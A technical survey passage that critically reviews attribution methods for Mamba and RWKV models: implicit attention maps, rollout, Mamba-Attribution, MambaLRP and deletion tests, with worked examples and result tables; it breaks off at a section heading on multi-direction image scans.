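Researchers debated similar problems before Mamba existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models with a bidirectional LSTM followed by one attention layer, on text classification, question answering and language inference. They compared attention weights with two other measures of importance: gradients, and the change in output after leaving out a word. Agreement was modest, with an average rank correlation on movie reviews of about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leaving words out. For one set of newsgroup posts, it was close to 0.1. For a simple model that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients on movie reviews was about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM had already mixed the words, so that a weight on a position was no longer a weight on the word there. The same doubt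 applies to Mamba's deeper layers.

"Attention Is Not Explanation" also changes the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. For one negative review, the model had put much of its attention on the word "waste". Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. A search for very different weights found a set that concentrated on "was" and gave the same prediction. The paper argues that a heat map highlighting "waste" is misleading if a different heat map fits the prediction equally well.

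*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that attention weights can't be separated from the rest of the model, because the model computes them with parameters trained together with everything else. Weights chosen by hand for each text don't come from any model. The paper also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. The counting argument from the free rows of $\alpha$ explains why many sets of weights lead to the same answer, since a movie review has 179 words on average and the classifier produces a single number.

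They proposed four tests. In the first, they trained models with equal weights on all words. On two news datasets, F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) fell by less than one point, and they dropped those datasets because attention that isn't needed for a task can't explain much. On diabetes records, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The second test measured how much the weights vary between models trained from different random seeds. In the third, they gave the trained weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. On movie reviews, its F1 was 0.905, compared with 0.863 for equal weights.

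For the fourth, they trained a complete second model to copy the first model's predictions while using different attention weights. Such models exist, but their weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace found, and on three of four datasets they were poor guides for the simpler model (0.700 on movie reviews). *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that the second model has to copy even the first one's mistakes, which pushes it toward similar attention, and adds that very different weights may be another valid explanation. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same training on question answering and language inference and did not get different weights.

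### Applying the tests to recurrences

Shuffling weights makes little sense for a recurrence, because the entries of its matrix share coefficients. For example, a layer with one state number can have the matrix rows $(1)$, $(0.5,1)$ and $(0.1,0.2,1)$. Swapping the first two weights of the last row gives $(0.2,0.1,1)$. Rows 2 and 3 then begin with $(0.5,1)$ and $(0.2,0.1)$, which aren't multiples of each other, so no recurrence with one state number can produce them. A larger state allows more patterns, but the coefficients still have to come from the tokens. One could instead shuffle the step sizes among the tokens, which keeps the recurrence valid but changes many rows at once.

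Searching each text for alternative weights is even less informative because, by the counting argument, in a single channel every row after the first has them.

The correlation test can also be applied to implicit attention matrices, with one precaution. Jain and Wallace computed gradients with the attention weights held fixed. In a single recurrent layer, the gradient with fixed coefficients is the implicit attention matrix, so comparing them would show perfect agreement whatever the model does. A useful test has to compare the matrix with the full gradient or with the effect of leaving tokens out.

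All four of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests can be adapted to recurrences. The one that trains a second model suits them best because that model's weights come from a real recurrence. Their measure of distance between weights assumes positive weights that sum to one, which holds for the early form of RWKV but not for Mamba. The scale of Mamba's entries is also arbitrary. Doubling both the map that computes $B_t$ and the learned skip weight $d$, then halving the final projection, doubles every scan-only entry without changing the block's output. Any comparison has to remove this scale first.

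Some tests similar to the equal-weights test exist for Mamba, where the counterpart of equal weights is a recurrence with constant coefficients. Gu and Dao found that Mamba's block did far worse on Selective Copying with S4 inside it, which shows that this task needs selection. Image classification may not need it. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes an earlier model, MambaOut, that removes the state-space layer from the Mamba block and still matches the original on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. The paper itself examines how much the Mamba blocks of a trained hybrid depend on selection.

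This complicates the evidence for the maps, because Ali and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues ran many of their tests on ImageNet classifiers. But MambaOut was a separate model trained from scratch, and a network with a scan may rely on it even if another network can do without one. Both groups cite *Attention is not Explanation*, but they evaluated their maps mainly by masking inputs and comparing the maps with object outlines, not with the tests from this dispute.

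### The case for freezing the coefficients

Holding the coefficients fixed is a deliberate way to show which tokens' content reached an output, given how the layer routed information for this text. Jain and Wallace gave a similar defense of their fixed-attention gradients, explaining that they wanted to know how the output responds to a word when the attention on it stays the same. Ali and colleagues also cite earlier work on Transformers that treated softmax as a constant and passed relevance only through the value path.

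Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe the frozen layer as a local, non-selective state-space model. Freezing keeps the total correct and avoids the noise of raw gradients. It also ranked inputs better in their deletion tests, where it was the most important of their three changes to Gradient × Input. A ranking that ignores the coefficient path can still be good, for example if the tokens that set important gates also contribute important content. The decay example shows only that these tokens can differ, and how often they do has to be measured.

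Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, froze the coefficients to explain video classifiers. This let them split the state that the classifier reads exactly into one contribution per token. Going from these contributions to a class score requires an approximation, because later blocks transform what earlier blocks produced. At the last step, adding up contributions along the classifier's own weights reproduced the score exactly, but it gave credit to tokens that only lengthened the final vector, even though the normalization before the classifier cancels changes in length. They therefore used a direction based on the score's sensitivity.

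Restoring the coefficient path doesn't necessarily improve the explanation. Kakati and Puhan gave the coefficients their own share of the score. This share was negative in nine of VMamba's 14 blocks, while the content's share was positive in all of them. But the coefficients' share hardly predicted the effect of resetting the coefficients to their reference values. For very small changes, shares and effects agreed almost perfectly, so the mismatch came from the way large changes interact. The models they tested were simpler than the Mamba language models, with one state number per channel and no output gate.

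## From many matrices to one score per token

A Mamba language model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers and, by the count in *LaTIM* (2025), 1,024 channels in each. That makes 49,152 implicit attention matrices for one text, too many to inspect one by one. To get one score per token, Ali and colleagues adapted three procedures from Transformers. Wolf and colleagues later applied them to the full-block matrix.

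### Three ways to combine the matrices

Let $\alpha^{(\lambda,d)}$ be the matrix of channel $d$ in layer $\lambda$, in a model with $\Lambda$ layers and $D$ channels. All three procedures average over the channels:

$$\bar\alpha^{(\lambda)}=\frac1D\sum_{d=1}^{D}\alpha^{(\lambda,d)} .$$

For image models that scan in both directions, Ali and colleagues first add the matrices of the two directions.

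Raw attention then averages over the layers:

$$\rho_{\text{raw}}=\frac1\Lambda\sum_{\lambda=1}^{\Lambda}\bar\alpha^{(\lambda)} .$$

The explanation is the row of the result for the token from which the model makes its prediction. In a classifier, that token is usually a special classification token, and in a language model it is the last token of the text.

Raw attention treats position 5 in layer 20 as if it still held token 5, although earlier layers have mixed other tokens into it. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, developed attention rollout to deal with this mixing. The version for Mamba adds the identity matrix $I$ to each layer's average, to represent the skip connection, and multiplies the layers together:

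$$\rho_{\text{rollout}}=\big(I+\bar\alpha^{(\Lambda)}\big)\cdots\big(I+\bar\alpha^{(2)}\big)\big(I+\bar\alpha^{(1)}\big).$$

The order matters because matrix products don't commute. The last layer goes on the left, since it reads what the earlier layers produced.

One row per matrix is enough for raw attention, but rollout needs more. The last layer's row puts weight on many positions, and each of those has its own row in the layer below. For scan-only matrices, running the recurrence backwards avoids building them in full. Given a row of scores $r$ from the layers above, one computes

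$$z_i=r_iC_i+z_{i+1}\bar A_{i+1}$$

from the last token to the first, and the new score of token $j$ through that channel is $z_j\bar B_j$. The work per layer grows with $DLN$ for a text of length $L$, as it does for a single row.

Mamba-Attribution adds information about a particular class, so the explanation for "dog" can differ from the one for "cat". With $\bar g^{(\lambda)}$ for the gradient of the class score with respect to the block's output, averaged over channels, it computes

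$$\beta^{(\lambda)}=I+\big(\bar g^{(\lambda)}\odot\bar\alpha^{(\lambda)}\big)^+,\qquad \rho_{\text{attr}}=\beta^{(\Lambda)}\cdots\beta^{(1)} .$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $^+$ sets negative numbers to zero. This step needs the individual entries, so the backward shortcut no longer works.

The gradient has one number per token and the matrix has one per pair of tokens, but the printed formula doesn't specify whether a token's gradient multiplies its row or its column. If it multiplies the row, a negative gradient at the classification token would keep exactly the negative weights in that token's row of the last layer's matrix. If it multiplies the column, every earlier token would get its own factor.

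### Departures from the Transformer method

The model for Mamba-Attribution was a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. For each attention head $h$ with matrix $A^{(h)}$, it uses

$$I+\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(\nabla A^{(h)}\odot R^{(h)}\big)^+ ,$$

where $\nabla A^{(h)}$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights, and $R^{(h)}$ is the relevance that reaches each weight through layer-wise relevance propagation.

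Ali and colleagues name two changes. They take the gradient at the block's output, so that it reflects the gate as well as the scan, and they replace $R$ with the implicit attention matrix because this gave better maps in their trials. Both changes have drawbacks. The derivative with respect to a single weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the gradient at the scan's output $y_i$ times the token's value $x_j$. The gradient at the block's output lacks the factor $x_j$, so a token with a large weight and a value of zero can still get a high score. The second change replaces relevance that adds up to one in every layer, as in Chefer and colleagues' method, with implicit attention, which has no fixed total.

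The third change in the formula is the order of operations. Chefer and colleagues multiply gradient and relevance within each head, drop the negative products, and then average. Mamba-Attribution averages gradients and weights separately, then multiplies the averages. Suppose one channel has a gradient of 1 and a weight of 0.8, and another has −1 and −0.8. Multiplying first gives 0.8 in both channels, so both support the class and their average is 0.8, whereas averaging first gives $0\times0=0$.

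### Weights read as shares

Abnar and Zuidema started from a simplified Transformer layer that adds its attention output to its input, $V_{l+1}=V_l+WV_l=(W+I)V_l$, and ignores the matrices that transform the values. They then halved $W+I$ to get $0.5W+0.5I$, so that each row again adds up to one. They treated each weight as the proportion of information that one position passes to another. To score an input token, they multiplied the weights along each path through the layers and added the products. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) illustrates this with three tokens.

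In an example with two tokens and two layers, token 2 puts a weight of 0.6 on token 1 in the first layer and 0.2 in the second. Halving reduces these weights to 0.3 and 0.1. Token 1 contributes to the final position 2 directly through the second layer (0.1) and through the first layer followed by token 2's second-layer weight on itself, which includes the skip connection ($0.9\times0.3=0.27$). Token 1's share is therefore 0.37, and token 2 gets the remaining 0.63.

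Shares work here because multiplying matrices with non-negative entries and rows that sum to one gives another matrix with both properties. Mamba's matrices have neither property. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) describes the difference for Mamba-2, which uses a decay where softmax divides by a total. The early form of RWKV comes closest to the original assumptions, since its weights are positive and sum to one before the output gate shrinks them.

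The Mamba version of rollout omits the factor of 0.5. With softmax attention, this would only multiply the final map by two for every layer, which doesn't change the ranking of tokens. In Mamba, however, the scale of a layer's attention weights is arbitrary. If rescaling doubles them all without changing the model's outputs, rollout uses $I+2\bar\alpha$ instead of $I+\bar\alpha$ for that layer and can rank the tokens differently.

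Even for Transformers, the evidence for rollout is mixed. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural, and measured how much its answer changed when they blanked out each word. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.71 for rollout in the last layer and 0.29 for that layer's raw attention. On a sentiment classifier, where they compared the scores with gradients, the correlation was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. Chefer and colleagues object that rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens and can add up positive and negative contributions that should have cancelled. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) also criticizes rollout's assumption that information flows linearly through the network.

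Abnar and Zuidema's models had no causal mask, and they warned that in causal models rollout would favour early tokens. Suppose there are three tokens, and in every layer each spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. After two layers of rollout with halving, token 3 assigns 0.32 to token 1 and 0.24 to token 2, although each layer gave them equal weights. After 12 layers, token 1 has 94% of token 3's total weight. Abnar and Zuidema recommended normalizing for the number of tokens each position can see. The formulas for Mamba contain no such correction, although its matrices are causal too. Decay works against the bias by favouring recent tokens, so the net effect depends on the model.

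### Channels that cancel and layers that dominate

Averaging can erase a strong connection. If token $j$ has a weight of 0.8 in one channel and −0.8 in another, the average is zero. Suppose the token's value is 1 in both channels and the final projection subtracts the second channel from the first. The token then contributes $0.8-(-0.8)=1.6$ to the block's output. Averaging absolute values would give 0.8, but it would also give 0.8 if the projection added the two channels and the contributions cancelled. Any average of the weights alone is the same in both cases, because they differ only in the projection.

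Averaging can also create a connection that the model doesn't have. Suppose channel A moves token 1's content to position 2 in the first layer, and channel B moves position 2's content to position 3 in the second, each with a weight of 1. All other weights between different tokens are zero. Averaged over the two channels, each of these weights becomes 0.5, so rollout gives the path from token 1 to position 3 a weight of 0.25. But if the projections between the layers keep the channels separate, nothing from token 1 reaches position 3. Abnar and Zuidema averaged attention heads partly because a Transformer's feedforward layers mix them, but how much two particular channels mix depends on the trained weights.

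The sign of a whole Mamba layer is also a convention. Reversing the signs of the map that computes $B_t$, the skip weight $d$ and the final projection changes the sign of every implicit attention weight in the layer but leaves all of the model's outputs the same. Rollout then uses $I-\bar\alpha$ instead of $I+\bar\alpha$, and Mamba-Attribution keeps the entries it had set to zero and drops the ones it had kept. Two models that compute the same function thus get different explanations. The method can still work on trained models if training tends to produce one of the two conventions.

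Image experiments suggest that the signs carry information. Ali and colleagues got better object outlines from Mamba-Attribution by setting negative products to zero than by keeping them or taking absolute values. For rollout, averaging the channels worked better than taking their maximum or minimum. These results are practical reasons for the formulas, but they don't show that an entry of the combined map measures a flow of information.

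Size causes trouble across layers. Suppose the first layer gives token 3 an average weight of 5 on token 1, and the second gives it a weight of 0.5 on token 2. With only the identity added, the last row of the product is

$$\begin{bmatrix}0&0.5&1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\5&0&1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}5&0.5&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Token 1 scores ten times as high as token 2. But if the first block's final projection shrinks its output to a tenth and the second block's projection leaves its output unchanged, both tokens contribute equally when their values are equal. Rollout also ignores the size of the values in Transformers, but there softmax gives every layer the same total weight.

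Rescaling the rows doesn't reliably solve this when they contain negative entries. In the earlier three-token Mamba example, the last row of the scan-only matrix was $(-0.62,0.2,-1)$. Adding the identity gives $(-0.62,0.2,0)$, so the skip connection cancels token 3's weight on itself. The row now sums to $-0.42$, and dividing by that sum gives $(1.48,-0.48,0)$, which reverses the sign of both nonzero entries.

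A model's design can avoid some of these problems. *SSM-CGM* (2025), which forecasts blood glucose with a Mamba-2 layer, uses the same values and readout for all heads, so their weights are comparable before the model combines them. The paper still calls its maps "associational". For existing models, *LaTIM* rearranges the computation to measure each token's total contribution instead of averaging weights.

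### Language-model maps side by side

Ali and colleagues' first evidence for the maps was a visual comparison of matrices from Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, a Transformer trained on the same text. They used the first 64 tokens of passages from Lambada, a word-prediction test, and chose layers at a quarter, half and three quarters of each model's depth. They thought the two sets looked similar, and in both models links between distant tokens appeared in the deeper layers.

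Wolf and colleagues saw the same trend in their maps of Mamba-2.8B, RWKV-430M and RecurrentGemma-2B. RWKV's maps had distinct horizontal tiles, while Mamba's looked more continuous. The tiles may come from RWKV's output gate, which scales a whole row at once, though they didn't test this. They compared Mamba's maps with and without parts of the block, and found that the short convolution smooths the pattern and that the full-block matrix has more visible entries than the scan-only one.

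These pictures show less than they seem to. Both groups took the absolute values of the recurrent models' matrices and rescaled them to a common range. Since a causal matrix has zeros above the diagonal, this amounts to dividing by the largest absolute value. The three-token matrix becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\1.4&1&0\\-0.62&0.2&-1\end{bmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{bmatrix}0.71&0&0\\1&0.71&0\\0.44&0.14&0.71\end{bmatrix}.$$

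A matrix with weights a thousand times smaller, or with every sign reversed, would produce the same picture. A layer that barely affects the model can therefore look as active as one that determines its answer. For example, Ali and colleagues note that some columns of their Mamba maps, which show diffuse attention and no diagonal, have little activity in practice.

The Transformer maps use a different scale, because softmax makes each row sum to one. A faint row in a Mamba map can mean that the token received little from any position, which a softmax map can't show. Rescaling also affects the trend with depth, because distant links become easier to see when they grow or when the largest weight in the layer shrinks.

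Both groups judged the resemblance by eye, and some of it would appear in almost any causal model. Every causal attention map is triangular, and a recurrence with a constant decay produces a bright diagonal that fades with distance. Its map would look something like that of a Transformer head that attends to recent tokens, even if the model had learned nothing about language.

A long-range link in a deep layer may also reflect a general pull toward the start of the text rather than content. In *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) proved that in a simplified continuous version of Mamba, later tokens almost always converge to the direction of the first token or its opposite. The proof assumes, among other things, that all channels share one step size and one decay rate. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, a trained model without attention, they found that the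 weight on the first token grows with depth and dominates the later layers.

Comparing implicit attention with a map known to be correct would provide stronger evidence than resemblance to a Transformer. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) makes this comparison for small models trained to recall values paired with keys, and finds that their implicit attention is close to the ideal map for that task.

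## Tests that delete or restore inputs

Deletion and insertion tests measure how well a map ranks the inputs. Ali et al. and Wolf et al. used them as their main evidence that implicit attention reflects what a model does.

### How the tests are scored

In a deletion test, researchers rank the pixels or words by relevance, replace a growing share of them with something uninformative, such as black pixels, and run the model after each step. They do this twice, starting once with the most relevant inputs and once with the least relevant. They score each pass by the area under the curve of the model's output against the share deleted. A good ranking gives a small area in the first pass and a large area in the second.

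Suppose a model's score for a class is the sum of contributions of 3, 1 and 0 from tokens A, B and C. Deleting them in that order gives scores of 4, 1, 0 and 0, and deleting them in reverse gives 4, 4, 3 and 0. If we plot the score against the fraction of tokens deleted, the areas under the two curves are 1 and 3, a gap of 2. A ranking that wrongly puts B ahead of A has a gap of 0.67. Random rankings have an average gap of zero, because each order is as likely as its reverse.

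An insertion test starts from a blank input and restores the most relevant parts first. If it continues until the input is complete, it passes through the same inputs as least-relevant-first deletion, in reverse order. In the example, restoring A, B and C gives 0, 3, 4 and 4, which also has an area of 3. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues therefore reported only deletion results.

### Scan-only and full-block maps on images

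Ali and colleagues compared a Vision Mamba classifier with a vision transformer on the ImageNet validation set. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and tracked the share of images each model still classified correctly. Wolf and colleagues ran the same test on Vision Mamba with full-block matrices. The table gives the area under each accuracy curve as a percentage. "Attribution" means Mamba-Attribution for Mamba and the method of Chefer and colleagues for the transformer.

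| Map | Deleted first | Mamba, scan-only | Mamba, full-block | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Most relevant (lower is better) | 17.27 | 13.26 | 20.69 |
| Raw attention | Least relevant (higher is better) | 34.03 | 47.71 | 40.77 |
| Rollout | Most relevant | 18.81 | 12.83 | 20.59 |
| Rollout | Least relevant | 41.86 | 50.04 | 43.53 |
| Attribution | Most relevant | 16.62 | 11.35 | 15.35 |
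| Attribution | Least relevant | 39.63 | 51.31 | 48.09 |

With scan-only matrices, the class gradients in Mamba-Attribution brought no overall benefit. Mamba-Attribution beat rollout when the most relevant pixels were deleted first but lost when the least relevant were, and the gap between the areas for the two deletion orders is 23 points for both methods. Switching to full-block matrices widened this gap by 14 to 18 points for all three methods, to between 34 and 40 points. The full-block gaps differ by at most 6 points between methods. Including the convolution and the gate in the matrix therefore mattered more here than how the methods combine layers.

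This comparison is the strongest result for implicit attention on images, since the model and the test are the same and the scores improved in both orders. However, part of the gain could come from the convolution, which smooths the full-block maps. Ranking pixels by a smoother map may delete them in larger connected regions, which could hurt a classifier more than scattered holes do. Blurring the scan-only maps by a similar amount would test this, but Wolf and colleagues don't report this control.

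### Why scores from different models are hard to compare

The test doesn't support a comparison between the Mamba and transformer columns, because the scores also depend on how well each classifier tolerates deletion. Suppose one classifier averages 20% accuracy over the curve under random deletion and another averages 40%. The first then has a better most-relevant-first score and a worse least-relevant-first score before anyone has computed a map. The scan-only results for raw attention and rollout fit this pattern, with Mamba lower than the transformer in both orders.

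Ali and colleagues noticed this and suggested that Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches. They proposed blurring patches instead and warned that the scores don't show one model to be more explainable than another. They still used the comparison to argue that Mamba's maps are about as useful as a Transformer's, and that argument has the same problem.

Subtracting one area from the other removes a shift that affects both orders equally, but it doesn't correct for the range over which each model's accuracy can vary. A random ranking for each model would at least give a baseline for its scores, but neither paper includes one in its ImageNet results. Another useful baseline would be a fixed map that always highlights the centre, because photographers tend to put objects there.

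### Film reviews and science questions

For text, Ali and colleagues ran two tests on IMDB film reviews, using a small Mamba model and a BERT model (an older kind of Transformer) that had learned to classify the reviews as positive or negative. The activation test starts with every word in a review replaced by a marker for unknown words, restores the most relevant words first, and records the probability of the correct class. The pruning test replaces the least relevant words first and records how far the output moves from its original value.

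The curves for Mamba-Attribution were similar to those for the Transformer method on BERT, and sometimes better. The two models were plotted separately because their raw outputs have different scales and respond differently to random changes in the text. The result shows that the method gives usable rankings on reviews, but the test didn't compare Mamba-Attribution with another explanation of the same Mamba model.

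Wolf and colleagues made that comparison on IMDB, where full-block Mamba-Attribution did better than the scan-only version in both tests. They also tested RWKV and describe its results as comparable to those of Mamba and BERT. Within RWKV, they compared only maps with and without the output gate, and including the gate consistently helped. This supports including the gate in the RWKV matrix, but it doesn't show how the map would compare with gradients or any other established method on the same model.

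They also tested Mamba language models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, without training the models on the task. The results compare Mamba-Attribution built on the two kinds of matrix:

| Test | Model | Scan-only | Full-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation (higher is better) | 1.3B | 0.915 | 0.934 |
| Activation | 2.8B | 0.918 | 0.939 |
| Pruning (lower is better) | 1.3B | 1.765 | 1.588 |
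| Pruning | 2.8B | 1.239 | 1.082 |

The paper's table caption reverses which direction is better for both the activation and pruning scores. A higher activation area must be better, because restoring the right words early raises it, and the arrow in the heading of the activation columns points up. A lower pruning score must be better, because it is an error. If the caption were right, the full-block method would have lost all four comparisons, but the text reports that it won them.

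Full-block matrices did better in all four comparisons, raising the activation score by about 2% and cutting the pruning error by 10% to 13%. These gains are much smaller than the ones on images, and the paper gives no margins of error.

### MambaLRP, the main rival

MambaLRP, by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, in which each layer should pass on the same total relevance it received. To preserve this total, MambaLRP changes how gradients pass through three parts of the Mamba block. It treats the sigmoid inside SiLU and the recurrence's coefficients as constants, and it splits the relevance of the gated product equally between the gate and the scan. Each input's relevance is then the input multiplied by its modified gradient. Some relevance is still lost, mainly because of biases.

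The method never builds an implicit attention matrix, but it uses the same weights. With the coefficients frozen, the relevance of scan input $j$ in one channel is

$$R_j=x_j\sum_{i\ge j}G_i\,\alpha_{ij},$$

where $G_i$ is the modified gradient of the class score at scan output $i$. MambaLRP therefore differs from Mamba-Attribution mostly in how it combines the weights. It includes the token's value, keeps the signs, and follows each channel through the learned projections instead of averaging the channels first.

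Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured the gap between the two deletion areas. They tracked the logit of the predicted class, the model's score before softmax, instead of accuracy. They varied the masked share of the input from none to all and replaced masked pixels with zeros, which represent the average colour after the usual normalization. They used Vim-S, the small version of Vision Mamba, and Mamba language models of three sizes, fine-tuned on four text datasets: film-review sentences (SST-2), short biographies of medical workers (Medical BIOS), pairs of sentences that may contradict each other (SNLI), and tweets labelled by emotion. The table shows the results for images and the largest language model. Integrated gradients is a general method that averages gradients between a blank input and the real one.

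| Model and data | Rollout | Mamba-Attribution | Integrated gradients | MambaLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vim-S, ImageNet | 2.43 | 2.68 | 1.22 | 4.72 |
| Mamba-2.8B, SST-2 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 1.16 |
| Mamba-2.8B, Medical BIOS | 2.24 | 5.33 | 1.94 | 7.08 |
| Mamba-2.8B, SNLI | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2.8B, Emotion | 0.53 | 3.85 | 4.31 | 5.64 |

Random rankings scored close to zero, as expected. MambaLRP scored highest in all twelve combinations of text dataset and model size, with 1.15 to 3.4 times the score of Mamba-Attribution. The attention-based methods clearly beat gradients on images, but did so less reliably on text. On the tweets, for example, integrated gradients overtook Mamba-Attribution with the largest model.

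Some details of the test favoured MambaLRP. It explains the logit of the predicted class, the same quantity the test tracked, whereas rollout doesn't use the class. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had to write their own text versions of rollout and Mamba-Attribution because no code was available. For images, they used deletion scores to choose where in the network to apply an extra noise-reducing rule. That choice can't explain MambaLRP's lead, because even the worst setting they tried scored 4.20, compared with 2.68 for Mamba-Attribution.

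MambaLRP was also faster. On biographies with the 130-million-parameter model, it took 0.43 seconds per text without optimized software, compared with 2.16 for rollout and 2.67 for Mamba-Attribution. With optimized software, MambaLRP took 0.03 seconds. The paper gives no optimized times for the attention methods.

### What the ablation says about frozen coefficients

To see which rules mattered, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed them one at a time:

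| Version | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three rules | 1.98 | 4.72 |
| Without the SiLU rule | 1.94 | 4.62 |
| Without the gate rule | 1.72 | 4.02 |
| Without frozen coefficients | 0.58 | 0.14 |

Letting gradients flow through the coefficients made the image rankings almost useless. This is good evidence for freezing the coefficients in gradient-based methods, and it supports the choice behind implicit attention matrices.

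The fall to 0.14 is weaker evidence that the coefficient path doesn't matter, because gradients describe very small changes and deletion makes large ones. Kakati and Puhan gave the coefficients a share of relevance based on large changes, and their rankings were at least as good as MambaLRP's. The size of the fall is also puzzling, because a plain version of LRP, with only standard rules for linear, convolutional and normalization layers, scored 2.55 on ImageNet. If that version also passed relevance through the coefficients, the fall must depend partly on how the rules interact.

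The full-block matrix gives no credit to the gate's own input. When MambaLRP did the same, its score fell from 4.72 to 3.59 on ImageNet and from 1.98 to 1.58 on SST-2. Full-block maps may therefore lose some accuracy too, although nobody seems to have tested the matrix with credit split equally between the gate and the signal it multiplies.

### No direct test against full-block maps

The rollout and Mamba-Attribution baselines in the MambaLRP paper use scan-only matrices. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite the full-block work but didn't test it. On ImageNet, the deletion gap was 1.74 times as wide with full-block matrices as with scan-only Mamba-Attribution, and 1.76 times as wide with MambaLRP. These similar figures don't show which method is better, because one comes from accuracy with masking between 10% and 90% and the other from logits over the whole range.

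Later work doesn't appear to have filled this gap. Kakati and Puhan repeated the deletion test for MambaLRP on 1,000 ImageNet images with VMamba, but they didn't include implicit attention maps. For the smaller of two models, MambaLRP scored 3.88, compared with 2.54 for the best version of integrated gradients and 0.01 for random rankings. This confirms MambaLRP's advantage over gradient methods on a second architecture.

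*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) notes that few studies have examined explanation methods for Mamba in depth. It compares MambaLRP's maps with recordings of where people look in chest X-rays and in pictures of birds and faces, which measures the maps' plausibility rather than their faithfulness. The paper also describes MambaLRP as sending no relevance through the gate. That variant scored 3.59, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues recommend the equal split instead.

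Evidence for newer architectures is even more limited. No study appears to have run deletion tests on implicit attention maps of Mamba-2 or of a hybrid language model. *LaTIM* covers Mamba-2 but evaluates its maps on tasks with known answers, and it notes that MambaLRP exists only for the original Mamba. Liang and colleagues ran deletion tests on Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid, but they were testing a tracing method that doesn't use the implicit matrix. For RWKV, the IMDB curves seem to be the only published deletion results.

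### The effect of the replacement

Deletion produces inputs unlike those the model was trained on. When 70% of a photograph's pixels are blacked out, a model may fail because the image looks strange, not just because it contains less information. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) therefore scores only the first 10%, 20% and 30% of deletions. With larger masks, the result can mostly reflect unnatural inputs or saturation, where the score has already fallen so far that further deletions barely change it. In the range used by Ali and colleagues, half of the curve comes from images missing more than half of their pixels.

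Test results also depend on what replaces the deleted inputs. *ICE* (2026) tested explanations of Transformer language models in several languages, first by deleting words and then by replacing them with retrieved text. With retrieved text, scores for Llama 3.1 dropped to 35% in Hindi and 37% in Chinese, levels that the paper calls anti-faithful, while GPT-2's score in Hindi rose from 65% to 69%. For Mamba-based image models, Kakati and Puhan found that their method's lead over MambaLRP depended on the replacement.

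Deletion tests are harder to interpret for recurrent models because the replacement token sets its own coefficients. Take the earlier example with one state number, where token 1 has a value of 1, token 2 sets the decay to 0.1, and token 3 has a value of zero and leaves the state unchanged. The output is 0.1. If a blank replaces token 3 and sets the decay to 0.2, the output drops to 0.02. A deletion test would count this 80% drop as the importance of token 3, although the blank caused it by erasing part of the stored state. Many blanks in a row could erase the state almost completely. This might help explain why Vision Mamba seemed more sensitive to black patches, but the published tests don't separate the effect of removing the original patches from the effect of the black patches on the state.

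A test's result also depends on which output it measures. If the predicted class's logit falls from 10 to 6 while the runner-up's stays at 5, the logit drops by 4 but accuracy doesn't change. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) tracks how often the predicted label flips instead of how much its probability changes. It argues that on a test that tracks probability, a method that zeroes features and records the change in the prediction should in theory be unbeatable, because the method measures the same thing as the test.

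### What a good ranking leaves open

Deleting a token removes both its content and its effect on the coefficients. The test therefore measures each token's total effect and can't separate the value path from the coefficient path.

One token can also substitute for another. Suppose a classifier gives a review a score of 1 if it contains "awful" or "dreadful" and 0 otherwise, and a review consists of those two words and "film". Ranking "film" between the two negative words is a mistake. Deleting the most relevant words first exposes it, because the score stays at 1 until the last word is deleted, while the correct ranking brings it to 0 after two deletions. Deleting the least relevant words first doesn't, because both rankings then produce the same curve.

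Even a perfect ranking doesn't show which route the information took. In the earlier two-layer rollout example, token 1's share of 0.37 was the sum of a direct weight of 0.1 and a weight of 0.27 through token 2. A map with these two weights swapped would describe a different flow through the network but give token 1 the same share. Both maps rank token 2 above token 1, so every deletion and insertion test would give them the same score.

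## Image models with several scan directions

Vision Mamba (Vim) and similar classifiers cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. A 224-by-224-pixel image with 16-by-16-pixel patches becomes a 14-by-14 grid, which the model reads as a sequence of 196 tokens. A recurrence moves information only forwards, so in a single row-by-row scan the top-left patch would receive nothing from the rest of the image. The scan also places each patch one step from the patch to its right but 14 steps from the patch below. With a constant decay of 0.8 per step, a patch's contribution is multiplied by 0.8 when it reaches the patch to its right and by about 0.04 when it reaches the patch below.

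Vim deals with the first problem by scanning the rows forwards and backwards. VMamba, another image classifier, also scans the columns in both directions, so vertical neighbours are adjacent in two of its four scans. The survey *Mamba in Vision* (2024) lists many other routes, including zigzags, diagonals, spirals and Hilbert curves.

### Adding the directions together

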